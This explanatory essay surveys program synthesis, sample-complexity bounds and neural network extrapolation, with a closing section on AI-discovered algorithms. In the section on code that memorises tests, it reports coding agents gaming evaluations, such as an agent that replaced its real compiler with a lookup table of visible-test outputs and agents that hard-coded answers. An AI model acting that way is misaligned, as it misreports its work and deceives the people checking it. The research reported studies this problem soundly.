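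In a spreadsheet, the learner already has the rows it must fill in. Lee and colleagues run every program that fits the examples on those rows. Among the rows where the outputs disagree, they choose the one where the least helpful answer would still eliminate the most programs. They ask a language model, rather than the user, which output is right, and repeat until the remaining programs agree.

They compared this with randomly picking a program that fit the example, using one training example per task. A task counted as solved only if every test output was correct.

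| Tasks | Random fitting program | After separating the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Text transformation | 66.6% | 93.3% |
| Python functions | 70.6% | 85.9% |
| One-dimensional puzzles | 24.0% | 71.8% |

These figures cover only tasks whose candidates included both right and wrong programs, so they measure how well the method chooses. On the full sets, one version improved from 73% to 83%, from 65% to 72% and from 24% to 38%. The extra information comes from knowledge already in the language model, for instance that New Jersey is a state and "n, New Je" is not. This knowledge is in effect a second prior, over outputs instead of programs.

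### Larger languages admit more wrong programs

A small DSL avoids some wrong programs because it can't express them. For example, a language without branches or any way to measure a list could not express the competing program that stops after three numbers. In *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019), Padhi, Millstein and colleagues proved that if one language contains another, the larger one has at least as many programs that fit a given set of examples but are wrong.

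They also looked for the effect in practice, using 180 problems that each required finding a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time a loop runs and helps to prove code correct. In each round, the learner proposed a condition that fitted its examples so far, and a checker either proved it correct or returned a counterexample, which became a new example. They tried each problem in six languages, each containing the previous one.

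On one problem, the smallest language couldn't express a solution. With the next smallest, the learner took 19 rounds and a third of a second, and with the largest it took 88 rounds and 68 seconds. With the fourth language, it found the same invariant as with the largest, but in 57 rounds, because it made fewer wrong guesses.

Across all the problems, when a larger language slowed the learner down, the number of rounds rose in only 27% of cases. It stayed the same in 67%, where the delay came mainly from having more programs to search. Padhi and colleagues reduced the number of failures by running copies of the learner in parallel with languages of different sizes and taking the first solution any of them found.

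### Code that memorises the tests

Language models usually write in general-purpose languages, which can express a lookup table of answers to any finite set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests, and scored the results on hidden tests that combined the features from the visible ones.

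In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can execute. It wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The program it submitted looked up each test program in this table and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because it scored better on the visible tests. Choosing the shorter program would also have selected the table, since a table can be shorter than the true rule when the rule is long and the tests are few.

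Such deliberate memorising was rare. Agents more often wrote separate code for each feature, which failed when a test combined features. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping records couldn't use columns from two joined tables. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

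Agents seem to hard-code answers much more often when no reasonable general program passes the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 programming problems and let them see and edit the test files. On the 145 clear problems, the agents' rates of hard-coding ranged from 0% to 2.1%. On the other nine, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's rules, and the three agents hard-coded answers to two, three and four problems respectively. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, and the agents used models from 2025.

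One safeguard is to hold back some examples and choose the program that makes the fewest errors on them. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) does this with programs that a language model proposes. Held-back examples expose a table of memorised answers, which has no entries for them, but they work less well against a program that is wrong only on unusual inputs. Gabor and colleagues found three cases in which an agent's shortcut passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the problem in general, because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. Similarly, if the held-back examples in the running task also had at most three numbers, the program that returns nothing for longer lists would pass them all.

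## How many examples does it take to pin down a program?

The number of short programs is limited, and a wrong one is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, so there is a limit to how many examples a program learner needs. Learning theorists call this limit an Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. It is the main mathematical support for the claim that learning programs is sample-efficient.

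### Deriving the bound

Suppose a source produces random inputs independently, and a learner sees m of them with their correct outputs. A program's error is the probability that it is wrong on a new input from the same source.

A program whose error is more than ε gets each example right with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits all m examples with probability less than

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

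With an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, there are at most |Σ|^ℓ programs of length ℓ. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that any program of length ℓ has error above ε and still fits the examples is at most |Σ|^ℓ · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small tolerance δ and solving for ε gives

ε = [ℓ ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)] / m.

The learner usually doesn't know the length in advance, so the tolerance δ has to cover every length at once. One way is to give length ℓ the share 6δ/(π²ℓ²). These shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/ℓ² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6. The term ln(1/δ) then becomes ln(π²ℓ²/(6δ)), which is less than ln(2ℓ²/δ).

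A learner that tries programs in order of length stops at the shortest one that fits, and this is no longer than the true program. If the true program has L symbols, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's program has error at most

[L ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)] / m.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* proves the bound in this form, starting from a theorem that Valiant published in 1984.

For a program of 12 symbols from an alphabet of 32, with δ = 0.05, the first term is 12 × 3.47 ≈ 41.6 and the second is ln 5,760 ≈ 8.7. Reducing the error to 5% therefore takes about 50.2/0.05, or roughly 1,000 examples, and reducing it to 1% takes about 5,000. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% (δ = 0.001) adds only 78 examples to the 1,000, and adding one more symbol to the program adds about 72.

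The derivation does not require the candidates to be code. A network with ten weights, each stored in six bits, has as many possible settings as there are 12-symbol programs here, and essentially the same bound applies to any setting that fits the examples. Gradient training may not find such a setting, and for some short rules it provably needs far more data. The bound becomes useless for a network with billions of weights because the number of possible settings is so large.

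### Counting bits

Ellis and colleagues typically gave DreamCoder five to ten examples per task. The bound of a thousand is larger because it has to allow for the wrong programs that are hardest to detect, which fail on only slightly more than 5% of inputs. A random example exposes such a program about one time in 20. Most wrong programs fail on far more inputs, so fewer examples are enough to rule them out.

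Each of the program's 12 symbols takes five bits, so the program carries 60 bits and there are 2⁶⁰ candidates. If a wrong program matches each example with probability q, each example multiplies the expected number of wrong programs that remain by q, and so provides log₂(1/q) bits. If the output is a three-digit number from 000 to 999 and wrong programs match it only by chance, q is 1/1,000 and each example provides about 10 bits. Seven examples then leave an average of 2⁶⁰/1,000⁷ wrong programs, which is about 2^(−10), or 0.001. A yes/no label provides only one bit, so the same reduction takes 70 examples.

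| How often a wrong program matches an example | Bits per example | Examples that leave about 2^(−10) wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 10 | 7 |
| half the time | 1 | 70 |
| 95% of the time | 0.074 | about 950 |
| 99.9% of the time | 0.0014 | about 48,500 |
| always | 0 | no number is enough |

The figures of seven and 70 are idealised. They would hold if wrong programs matched the right one only by chance, but many share parts with it and so give many of the same answers. The rival that returns an empty list for more than three numbers belongs in the last row if the source never produces lists that long.

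The same count for the add-one-and-reverse task suggests that three examples are close to the minimum. The rule takes 24 bits and the three outputs contain about 27, which would leave about 0.17 wrong programs of the same length.

One experiment in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* comes close to the ideal case. The hidden rule was a parity, which checked whether ten fixed positions in a 100-bit string held an odd number of ones. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each label gives one bit of information. A learner that knows there are ten positions needs about 44 bits to identify them. The paper's learner, which used GPT-5 to propose programs, did no better than guessing with ten labels, but with 100 its program was right on every test string. The Occam bound guarantees nothing at either size. Even with 1,000 examples, it guarantees an accuracy of only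 46.7% if program length is counted in characters, or 76.5% if it is counted in Python's words and symbols.

### Counting the programs that remain

Wang and colleagues built SYNGUAR to calculate, during the search, how many examples are needed for a guarantee. It counts the programs that still fit the examples and uses that count in the bound in place of |Σ|^L. They required an error of at most 5% with 98% confidence.

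In the task of putting commas between four words, about 10⁴² programs fitted the first example, and the bound called for 2,018 more. After 12 examples only 18 programs were left, and the requirement had fallen to

(ln 18 + ln 50) / 0.05 ≈ 137.

The total was therefore 149 examples. The 137 used for the final check have to be new, because the first 12 were already used to select the 18 candidates. When to stop narrowing down the candidates and start the final check is a matter of judgement, but Wang and colleagues prove that their stopping rule never uses more than twice as many examples as the best possible rule.

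Their counts also show that real examples are far from providing a fixed number of bits each. The second example eliminated about 73 bits' worth of programs, the third 27 and the fourth 22, while the last two eliminated only two bits and one bit. The early examples rule out programs that have little in common with the right one, but programs similar to it take many more examples to rule out.

On the 16 text-editing tasks, SYNGUAR needed 197 examples on average. It returned the intended program in 94% of runs, compared with 34% when the synthesiser had four examples. Wang and colleagues also tested 59 tasks from a standard benchmark, using a language that allowed if-then-else branches. These tasks took 357 examples on average, and the synthesiser found the intended program in every run for 53 of them. With only the benchmark's own examples, it solved 36.

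The guarantee required many more examples for programs with branches. For one task, 213 examples were enough for a program without branches, but a program with one branch needed about 1,300 and a program with two needed about 2,400.

### Better priors and chosen examples

A few hundred examples is still far more than a user would type into a spreadsheet. SYNGUAR needs so many partly because it treats all the remaining programs as equally plausible and takes its examples at random. Chan and Cotterell give bounds for a learner that does neither.

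This version of the Occam bound replaces L ln|Σ| with ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the program. Under a plain length prior, a 60-bit program has p = 2^(−60). If a language model instead gives the same program a probability of one in a million, about 340 random examples are enough for 5% error at 95% confidence. This reduces only the task data needed, because the higher probability comes from what the model learned in pretraining.

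A learner that chooses its inputs needs at most about log₂(1/p)/γ questions if every answer is certain to provide at least γ bits. For the 60-bit program and one bit per answer, that is 60 questions. This number doesn't rise as the allowed error ε shrinks, whereas the number of random examples grows in proportion to 1/ε. A wrong program that errs on one input in a thousand may fit a thousand random examples, but a single question about such an input rules it out. In tests on Python functions, Chan and Cotterell's method used up to 10.5 fewer examples than an agent that chose its own questions.

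The method's pool of possible questions comes from the same source as the test inputs, however, so its guarantee doesn't extend beyond that source.

### A small error is not an exact match

All these bounds belong to the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes the theory's aim as making few mistakes on "a fresh input from the same distribution". A PAC guarantee does not cover inputs from a different distribution.

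For instance, suppose a source picks two whole numbers at random from 0 to 19, and the true rule outputs yes if the left number is at least as large as the right one. A learner might settle on "the left number is larger". The two rules disagree only on ties, which make up one pair in 20, so the learner's rule has an error of 5% and meets the guarantee. But the learner's rule would be wrong on every input in a later batch that contained only ties.

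The example is a small version of one that *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) uses to distinguish low average error from exact learning, which means a correct answer on every possible input. With 20-bit numbers, ties occur about once in a million pairs. The paper proves that with fewer than about half a million random examples, any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify whichever of the two rules it handles worse. A preference for short programs doesn't remove this limit, because it can favour only one of the rules and the other might be true. If the examples are chosen rather than random, a single tie is enough to tell the rules apart.

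In general, then, a small error doesn't make extrapolation safe. Extrapolation is safe if the examples and the prior together single out a program that gives the same outputs as the true one everywhere. For some families of rules, a small error is enough to show this, because every wrong rule has a large error. For example, every wrong parity rule fails on half of all strings, so a learner that considers only parity rules and gets its error on random strings below 50% must have found the right one. This isn't true of the list programs, because a wrong program can match the true one on all the short lists and differ only on long ones.

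Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, work out when a learner can be exactly right at every length. Their learner is given the correct label for every string of 0s and 1s up to some maximum length, and returns the simplest rule that fits. One family of rules they study is finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of c states they are in. They prove that strings of length up to 2c − 2 are always enough, because any two such automata with at most c states that follow different rules disagree on some string that short.

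An automaton that checks whether a string has an odd number of 1s needs two states. Labels for the seven strings of length two or less, including the empty one, are enough to identify it, and the identified automaton is then right about strings of a million symbols. For an automaton with ten states, the labelled strings must include every string of up to 18 symbols, 524,287 in all.

Chen and colleagues also show that for context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as balanced brackets, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the grammar. If one could, we could decide whether two grammars are equivalent by testing every string up to that length, but mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this. The same limit applies to general-purpose programming languages. Some length is enough for any particular program, but there is no general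 way to calculate one from the program's size.

Choosing the simplest rule that fits the examples minimizes the maximum example length needed to learn all rules up to a given complexity. The examples only have to rule out rivals that are at least as simple as the true rule. The learner therefore never needs a long list to reject the 12-symbol rival when the six-symbol list program is the true rule, but if the rival is true, the learner will be wrong until it sees a list of four numbers.

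### Solomonoff's bound on total error

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting a sequence of bits one at a time, with the correct bit revealed after each prediction. The method doesn't assume that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed source. It starts with every program in a universal language and gives each k-bit program the weight 2^(−k). It then discards programs that contradict the bits revealed so far and predicts from the weights of the rest.

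A simplified version shows why the number of mistakes is limited. Suppose the predictor always makes the prediction backed by most of the remaining weight. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of that weight belonged to programs it can now discard. The total starts at no more than 1, so after n mistakes it is at most 2^(−n). But the true program is never contradicted and keeps its weight of 2^(−k), so n can't exceed k. If a 60-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most 60 mistakes, however long the sequence is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a somewhat looser limit for Solomonoff's predictor: about 1.4 mistakes per bit, or 83 in this case.

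Solomonoff's theorem also covers sources with some randomness. Let M_t be the predicted probability that bit t is a 1, and μ_t the true probability given the earlier bits. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives a limit that depends on the prior weight of the source. If the shortest description of the source takes k bits, that weight is roughly 2^(−k), and the limit becomes

Σ_t E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≲ (k ln 2)/2,

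where E is the average over the sequences that the source can produce. For 60 bits, the squared errors add up to no more than about 21 over an infinite sequence. The only assumption about the source, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, is that a computer could calculate its probabilities.

This guarantee is stronger than the Occam bound in one respect, because it still holds if the sequence changes pattern partway through. But the predictor has to see the correct answer after each mistake, and the theorem doesn't limit when the mistakes occur. A sequence might consist of zeros up to step 10¹⁰⁰ and ones after that. Its program is short, because 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few symbols to write, and a predictor that has seen only zeros will be wrong when the change comes. Because there are always short programs of this kind, the predictor's confidence in a correct pattern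 approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The theorem is therefore little help to a learner that studies three short lists and then has to handle long ones without feedback.

The method is also uncomputable, and a computer can only approach its predictions in the limit (*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, 2011).

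### Program length and running time

The add-one-and-reverse program has six symbols whether it runs on three numbers or a thousand, but running it on a thousand takes hundreds of times as many steps. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) ask whether the program's length or the number of steps determines how many examples a learner needs.

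One goal is to learn any function that a computer can calculate in T steps. A feedforward network can represent such a function if its size grows with T, but then the number of examples that suffice to learn it also grows with T. Another goal is to learn any function that has a program of at most S symbols. The logarithm of the number of such programs is proportional to S, so by the Occam bound, the number of examples that suffice is roughly proportional to S, no matter how long the programs run.

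The difference comes from repeating the same rule. Suppose there are N possible rules for a single step. A computation that repeats one rule throughout has only N possibilities. If it can use a different rule at each of T steps, there are N^T combinations, and the logarithm in the bound is T times as large. With 60-bit rules and 100 steps, the logarithm is 60 bits for a repeated rule and 6,000 bits if the rule can change at every step.

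Code gets this benefit from loops. Any learner that reuses one rule gets it too, including a language model that applies the same weights to produce each word. Joshi and colleagues construct a family of such rules that can imitate any Turing machine (a simple theoretical model of a computer) with a given number of internal states. A machine with ten states has 60³⁰ possible rule tables, and their bound gives about 5,000 examples for 5% error at 95% confidence, whether the machine runs for a hundred steps or a million.

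Counting works only when the number of possible rules is finite. If a rule contains numbers that can vary continuously, theorists often use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family of rules can label in every possible way. Joshi and colleagues show that for some families, a learner that sees only final answers needs a number of examples proportional to T, even though the same rule is reused at every step. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that almost any rate of growth between constant and proportional to T can occur. If the examples also show every intermediate step, the number needed doesn't depend on T, provided the VC dimension of the single-step rules is finite.

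Joshi and colleagues' results cover only new inputs from the training source and a fixed number of steps, so they don't show that a learned rule will handle longer runs. They do show how much seeing intermediate steps reduces the computation needed for learning. For the Turing machines, each recorded step reveals one entry of the rule table, and the learner only has to copy the entries down. When the learner sees only final answers, the same number of examples may be enough to identify a good rule, but the learner may have no practical way to find it. Joshi and colleagues prove that this happens even when each step only compares a weighted sum of recent bits with a threshold, assuming that certain small circuits are hard to learn, as standard cryptographic assumptions imply.

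## Do neural networks only interpolate?

The theorems about repeated rules cover new inputs from the same source as the training data. Gradient-trained networks often give wrong outputs on inputs from elsewhere. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains how this happens in one common kind of network.

They studied feedforward networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds an offset, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. For a single input x, the output is max(0, wx + b), so its graph is flat on one side of a bend at x = −b/w and sloped on the other. A network with one layer of these units adds up many such graphs, so its own graph is a chain of straight pieces.

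Suppose the network trains on y = x² with inputs between −1 and 1. If it has many bends in that range, its straight pieces can follow the curve closely. The curve has slope 2 at x = 1, so the last piece has a slope of about 2. If it has no bends beyond x = 1, the network continues along that piece and predicts about 2x − 1 for every larger x.

| x | True value | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
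| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| 2 | 4 | about 3 |
| 10 | 100 | about 19 |

Real networks have some bends outside the training range. Xu and colleagues account for these using an idealised two-layer network that is infinitely wide and trains in infinitely small steps. They prove that as the input moves away from the origin in any direction, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance. For a network with one input, counting the bends gives the same rate. If the weights and offsets start as random numbers from the same bell curve, the fraction of bends more than t from zero is about 0.64/t, or 6% for t = 10. Training barely moves the bends in the idealised network, so there are still few bends far from the origin that could change the slope.

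Ordinary networks behaved the same way. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained networks beyond the training range, and the R² of the fit (1 is perfect) was always above 0.99. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. More examples between −1 and 1 would not correct the prediction for x = 10, because they only improve the fit within that range.

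A straight line still gives predictions for inputs outside the data, and these are poor for x² but perfect for a linear function. Xu and colleagues prove that the idealised network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough data and the support of the data covers every direction from the origin. Two well-chosen examples per input number are enough, so six are enough for a function of three numbers. Reversing a list of three numbers is linear, since each output copies one input. But training on lists of numbers from 0 to 9 doesn't meet the condition on directions, because the lists contain no negative numbers and so seven of the eight combinations of signs are missing. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, errors were much larger when the training data left out some directions.

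### Failures on longer inputs

Many tests of extrapolation use longer inputs instead of larger numbers. In an early large study of this kind, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks and tested them on longer sequences than any in training. They sorted the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies problems by the memory a machine needs to solve them. Regular tasks, such as checking whether a string has an odd number of 1s, need only a fixed number of states. Context-free tasks need a stack, a pile of symbols from which the machine can reach only the top one. Context-sensitive tasks need a tape on which the machine can reach any symbol.

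Reversing a string requires a stack. The machine puts each symbol on the stack as it reads, then takes them off in the opposite order. The add-one-and-reverse task is therefore above the regular level, even though its program has only six symbols.

Delétang and colleagues tested recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a fixed-size memory. They also tested transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, which process all the symbols in parallel and use an operation called attention to combine information from different positions. On the non-regular tasks, simple recurrent networks and transformers failed on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Some failed even though they could fit the training data perfectly, and more data and training time did not help. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, could also handle tasks that need a counter. Only networks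 with a stack or tape attached succeeded on the context-free and context-sensitive tasks. Each score is the best of ten random starts, so one unlucky run can't explain the failures.

This is strong evidence that fitting the examples perfectly is not enough. But the networks had to answer without writing down intermediate steps, and the hierarchy is a poor predictor of which tasks transformers can learn. They can learn some tasks that need a counter, yet they fail on regular ones such as the odd-or-even test.

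### Building the right operation into the network

A network with a stack succeeds at reversal because its designer gave it the memory the task needs. Xu and colleagues found something similar for arithmetic operations. One of their tasks was to find the shortest path between two points in a graph whose edges have lengths. A standard algorithm computes

d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_(k−1)(v) + w(v, u)],

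where d_k(u) is the shortest distance to point u using at most k edges, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. A graph network has a similar structure. In each round it runs the same small ReLU network on every pair of neighbouring points and combines the results for each point.

Graph networks usually combine the results by adding them. The small network then has to make up for the missing minimum, which is not linear, so it goes wrong outside the training range. If the designer builds the minimum into the architecture, the small network only has to learn to add a distance and an edge length, which a ReLU network can extrapolate because addition is linear. In the experiments, networks with the built-in minimum predicted well on graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths, while those that used sums did not. The choice mattered much less within the training range, so ordinary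 testing on new examples from the same source could easily have missed the difference.

Changing the inputs can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict how several bodies move under gravity. Given each body's mass, position and velocity, the networks extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. The researchers then gave them, for every pair of bodies, the quantity

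m_v (x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|³,

where m_v is the mass of body v and x is a position. This adds no information, because the networks already had the masses and positions. But it contains the nonlinear part of Newton's law of gravity, so only linear steps remain to learn, and predictions outside the training range improved.

These results count against the idea that networks can't extrapolate, but they also show how much the designer contributes. Building `min` into a network is like including `min` in a DSL. If an experiment compares a program learner whose language contains the right operation with a plain network that lacks it, the result partly reflects that design choice. Whether a built-in operation helps can also depend on the network's depth. When Xu and colleagues replaced ReLU units with units that square their input, two-layer networks extrapolated quadratic functions well, but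 four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces polynomials of higher degree.

### Which tasks transformers extend

Language models use a general-purpose architecture, so their designers don't pick an operation for each task. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless found tasks on which transformers generalize to much longer inputs than they were trained on, and proposed a way to predict which tasks these are.

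In their counting task, the transformer receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write 2 3 4 5 and stop. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. The numbers in training ranged from 0 to 155, so only the length was new. A short rule solves the task: if the latest number equals the endpoint, stop; otherwise, write the next number. The transformer runs once for each token (a number, word or piece of a word) it produces. This repetition acts as a loop, so the rule only has to describe a single pass.

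Zhou and colleagues describe what one pass can do with RASP-L, a small programming language in which every line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. RASP-L has no loops or branches because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. One transformer can represent the rule for inputs of every length.
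2. The rule is simple, meaning that it can be written in RASP-L.
3. The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter RASP-L program that fits them but fails elsewhere.

This closely resembles the argument for programs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that transformers also tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. Researchers call this kind of preference for short rules a simplicity bias. It would work like DreamCoder's length prior, but it would come from the architecture and gradient training instead of being programmed in.

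Whether a function is simple depends on the measure. An earlier proposal was that networks prefer low-degree polynomials, but Zhou and colleagues found a simple case where RASP-L correctly predicts a transformer's behavior and polynomial degree does not. They offer RASP-L as a tool for prediction and do not claim that a trained network's weights resemble a compiled program. They also neither expect nor find perfect accuracy at unlimited lengths.

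There is no known program for adding numbers, copying a sequence or checking parity (whether a count is odd or even) in RASP-L, which has no loops. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) adds a loop by running the same layers repeatedly, with more rounds for harder inputs. This improved length generalisation on all three tasks.

More recent work uses C-RASP, a precisely defined mathematical language built around counting. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether a string contains more a's than b's. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found an efficient procedure that decides whether C-RASP can express a given regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. They then trained small transformers on 125 regular languages to track the machine's state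 after each symbol, using strings of up to 50 symbols for training and up to 500 for testing. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond length 50 on the languages that C-RASP can express, but usually collapsed soon after length 50 on the others.

The reported curves come from the best successful run for each language, after a search over network sizes and up to 1,000 random starts. They show what training can achieve with this much selection, not what a single run usually achieves. The failures are stronger evidence because they occurred despite the same selection.

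C-RASP can express the set of strings with an even number of a's and at most k of them, for any k. The theory therefore predicts that transformers can generalize to longer strings on this task, yet they fail even at k = 50. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain this by the length of the C-RASP formula. A formula can list the permitted counts 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50, but the list grows in proportion to k. A formula that checks for more than k a's only has to contain the number k, which takes about log k digits. They prove that a sufficient number of training strings grows at most exponentially with the formula's size. This upper bound is exponential in k for the even-number task but only polynomial in k for the more-than-k task. In their experiments, transformers generalized much better on the second kind of task.

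These are upper limits, so they help explain the failure but don't prove that it must happen. Both rules take about one line of Python, and the difference between them appears only in the language that suits a transformer, much as the order of the general rule and its rival reversed between the languages with R and R*.

### Writing out the steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. A language model can get around this by writing intermediate steps before its answer, a technique called chain of thought. Each pass through the network reads the text so far and adds another token. A longer problem gets more passes, and each pass only has to carry out one short step. In effect, the network executes a procedure, with its fixed weights as the instructions and the text as working memory.

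This changes what the network has to extrapolate. It has to keep performing a familiar step correctly in a longer text, instead of finding a long computation's result at once. Whether it can do so depends on how the steps are written. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found this in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, where they trained transformers with 25 million weights on written solutions to three tasks.

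One task was to decide whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. An obvious method is to go through the string and write down after each bit whether the count so far is odd or even. The calculation at each step is trivial, but the network also has to find the right bit by its position, such as the 37th bit at the 37th step. Transformers have trouble doing this on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

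Kraus and colleagues also used a format that avoids the problem. The network writes "even" and "odd" in turn, starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the string. For 1101, which has three 1s, it writes

even, odd, even, odd

and the last word is the answer. At each step the network only compares two counts and switches from the previous word to the other one, and C-RASP can express both operations. After training on lengths of up to 30, the network extended this format reliably to length 60. With the standard format it failed.

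Another task was to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. Here it helped to attach a unique label, or signpost, to each item in the input. The network could then find an item by matching its label instead of counting positions. With signposts it extended the task to 1.7 times the training length, and it did better still when the written steps also recorded each change. (These results come from the three best runs for each format, which Kraus and colleagues chose with a validation set that included longer inputs.)

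They also prove that, under an idealised model of learning with a fixed alphabet and standard ways of marking positions, length generalisation for a transformer that writes out steps is guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰. These are problems that certain circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, whatever the size of the input. In theory such a transformer can carry out any computation, but it may not learn to do so from short examples. With an unlimited supply of signposts, it can learn to simulate any Turing machine at all lengths, and the text it writes grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. Gradient training does not follow the idealised model exactly, so neither theorem establishes what a particular language model can do.

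The errors that Sinha and colleagues studied also still accumulate, because writing out steps makes a network's computation more like a program's but does not make each step exact.

### Is training a form of program synthesis?

If a network can execute a procedure, it may also have found one during training. The best-understood example is the small network that learned to add modulo 113 by placing numbers around a circle. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score based on

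cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for several whole numbers k. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113 and every cosine equals 1. One value of k is barely enough to separate neighbouring answers. For an answer that is off by one, the cosine is 0.998 when k = 1 but −0.61 when k = 40. Adding the scores for several values of k makes the right answer stand out.

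The training data didn't describe this method, and the network could have kept fitting the data with its memorised answers. Something else in training must have favoured the more compact method, though "simplicity" may not be the right name for it.

Furman hypothesises that this happens widely and explains why deep learning works. Image networks offer some support. Researchers who traced the connections in one of them found a car detector that combines the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which are built from detectors for simpler shapes. Those simpler detectors also help recognise many other objects. Furman concedes that such cases don't show that networks always learn this way, or explain how gradient training could find good algorithms among so many possible ones.

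In the comments on Furman's essay, a student of Solar-Lezama's objected to the name "program synthesis", saying that it has been an established term for about 60 years and refers to techniques that search restricted spaces of programs. Furman had contrasted deep learning with brute-force search and with methods that rely on a hand-chosen representation. But brute-force search is the first technique in Solar-Lezama's course, and the student asked for any work in the field that doesn't choose a representation suited to the problem. Furman replied that "synthesis" was meant to suggest constructing programs instead of listing them, and that the essay was really arguing against the view that networks are black boxes that merely approximate functions.

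The commenter then reread the essay with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis" and found it much clearer but less surprising. The commenter expected networks to find fairly simple solutions made of parts, though not the simplest ones.

The definition matters because if any trained network counts as a synthesised program, it becomes harder to ask what is gained by storing a rule as Python code instead of weights. The hypothesis also explains why a network might extrapolate but doesn't predict when it will. RASP-L and C-RASP are more useful for that because each specifies a particular language and gives falsifiable predictions.

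### New algorithms in 2026

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, such as adding a large collection of numbers. Fortnow quotes this remark in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) and admits not having imagined that AI models would be finding proofs themselves less than five years later.

One of these results is an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a given value, for example "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c above zero (Computational Complexity, *The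 Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Many other results about the difficulty of problems relied on it.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. The result also has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI independently reached a similar result with its own model. Some arguments that transformers can't perform certain tasks assumed the hypothesis, so those arguments no longer hold. The results on ReLU networks and C-RASP do not depend on it.

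No training text could have contained the 3-SAT algorithm, since nobody had found it before. If the claim that networks only interpolate means that an AI system built on a network can't find algorithms that differ in important ways from the ones it trained on, this result refutes it. One could still call the algorithm interpolation because it combines known techniques, but by that standard most human mathematics is interpolation too, and the claim no longer rules anything out.

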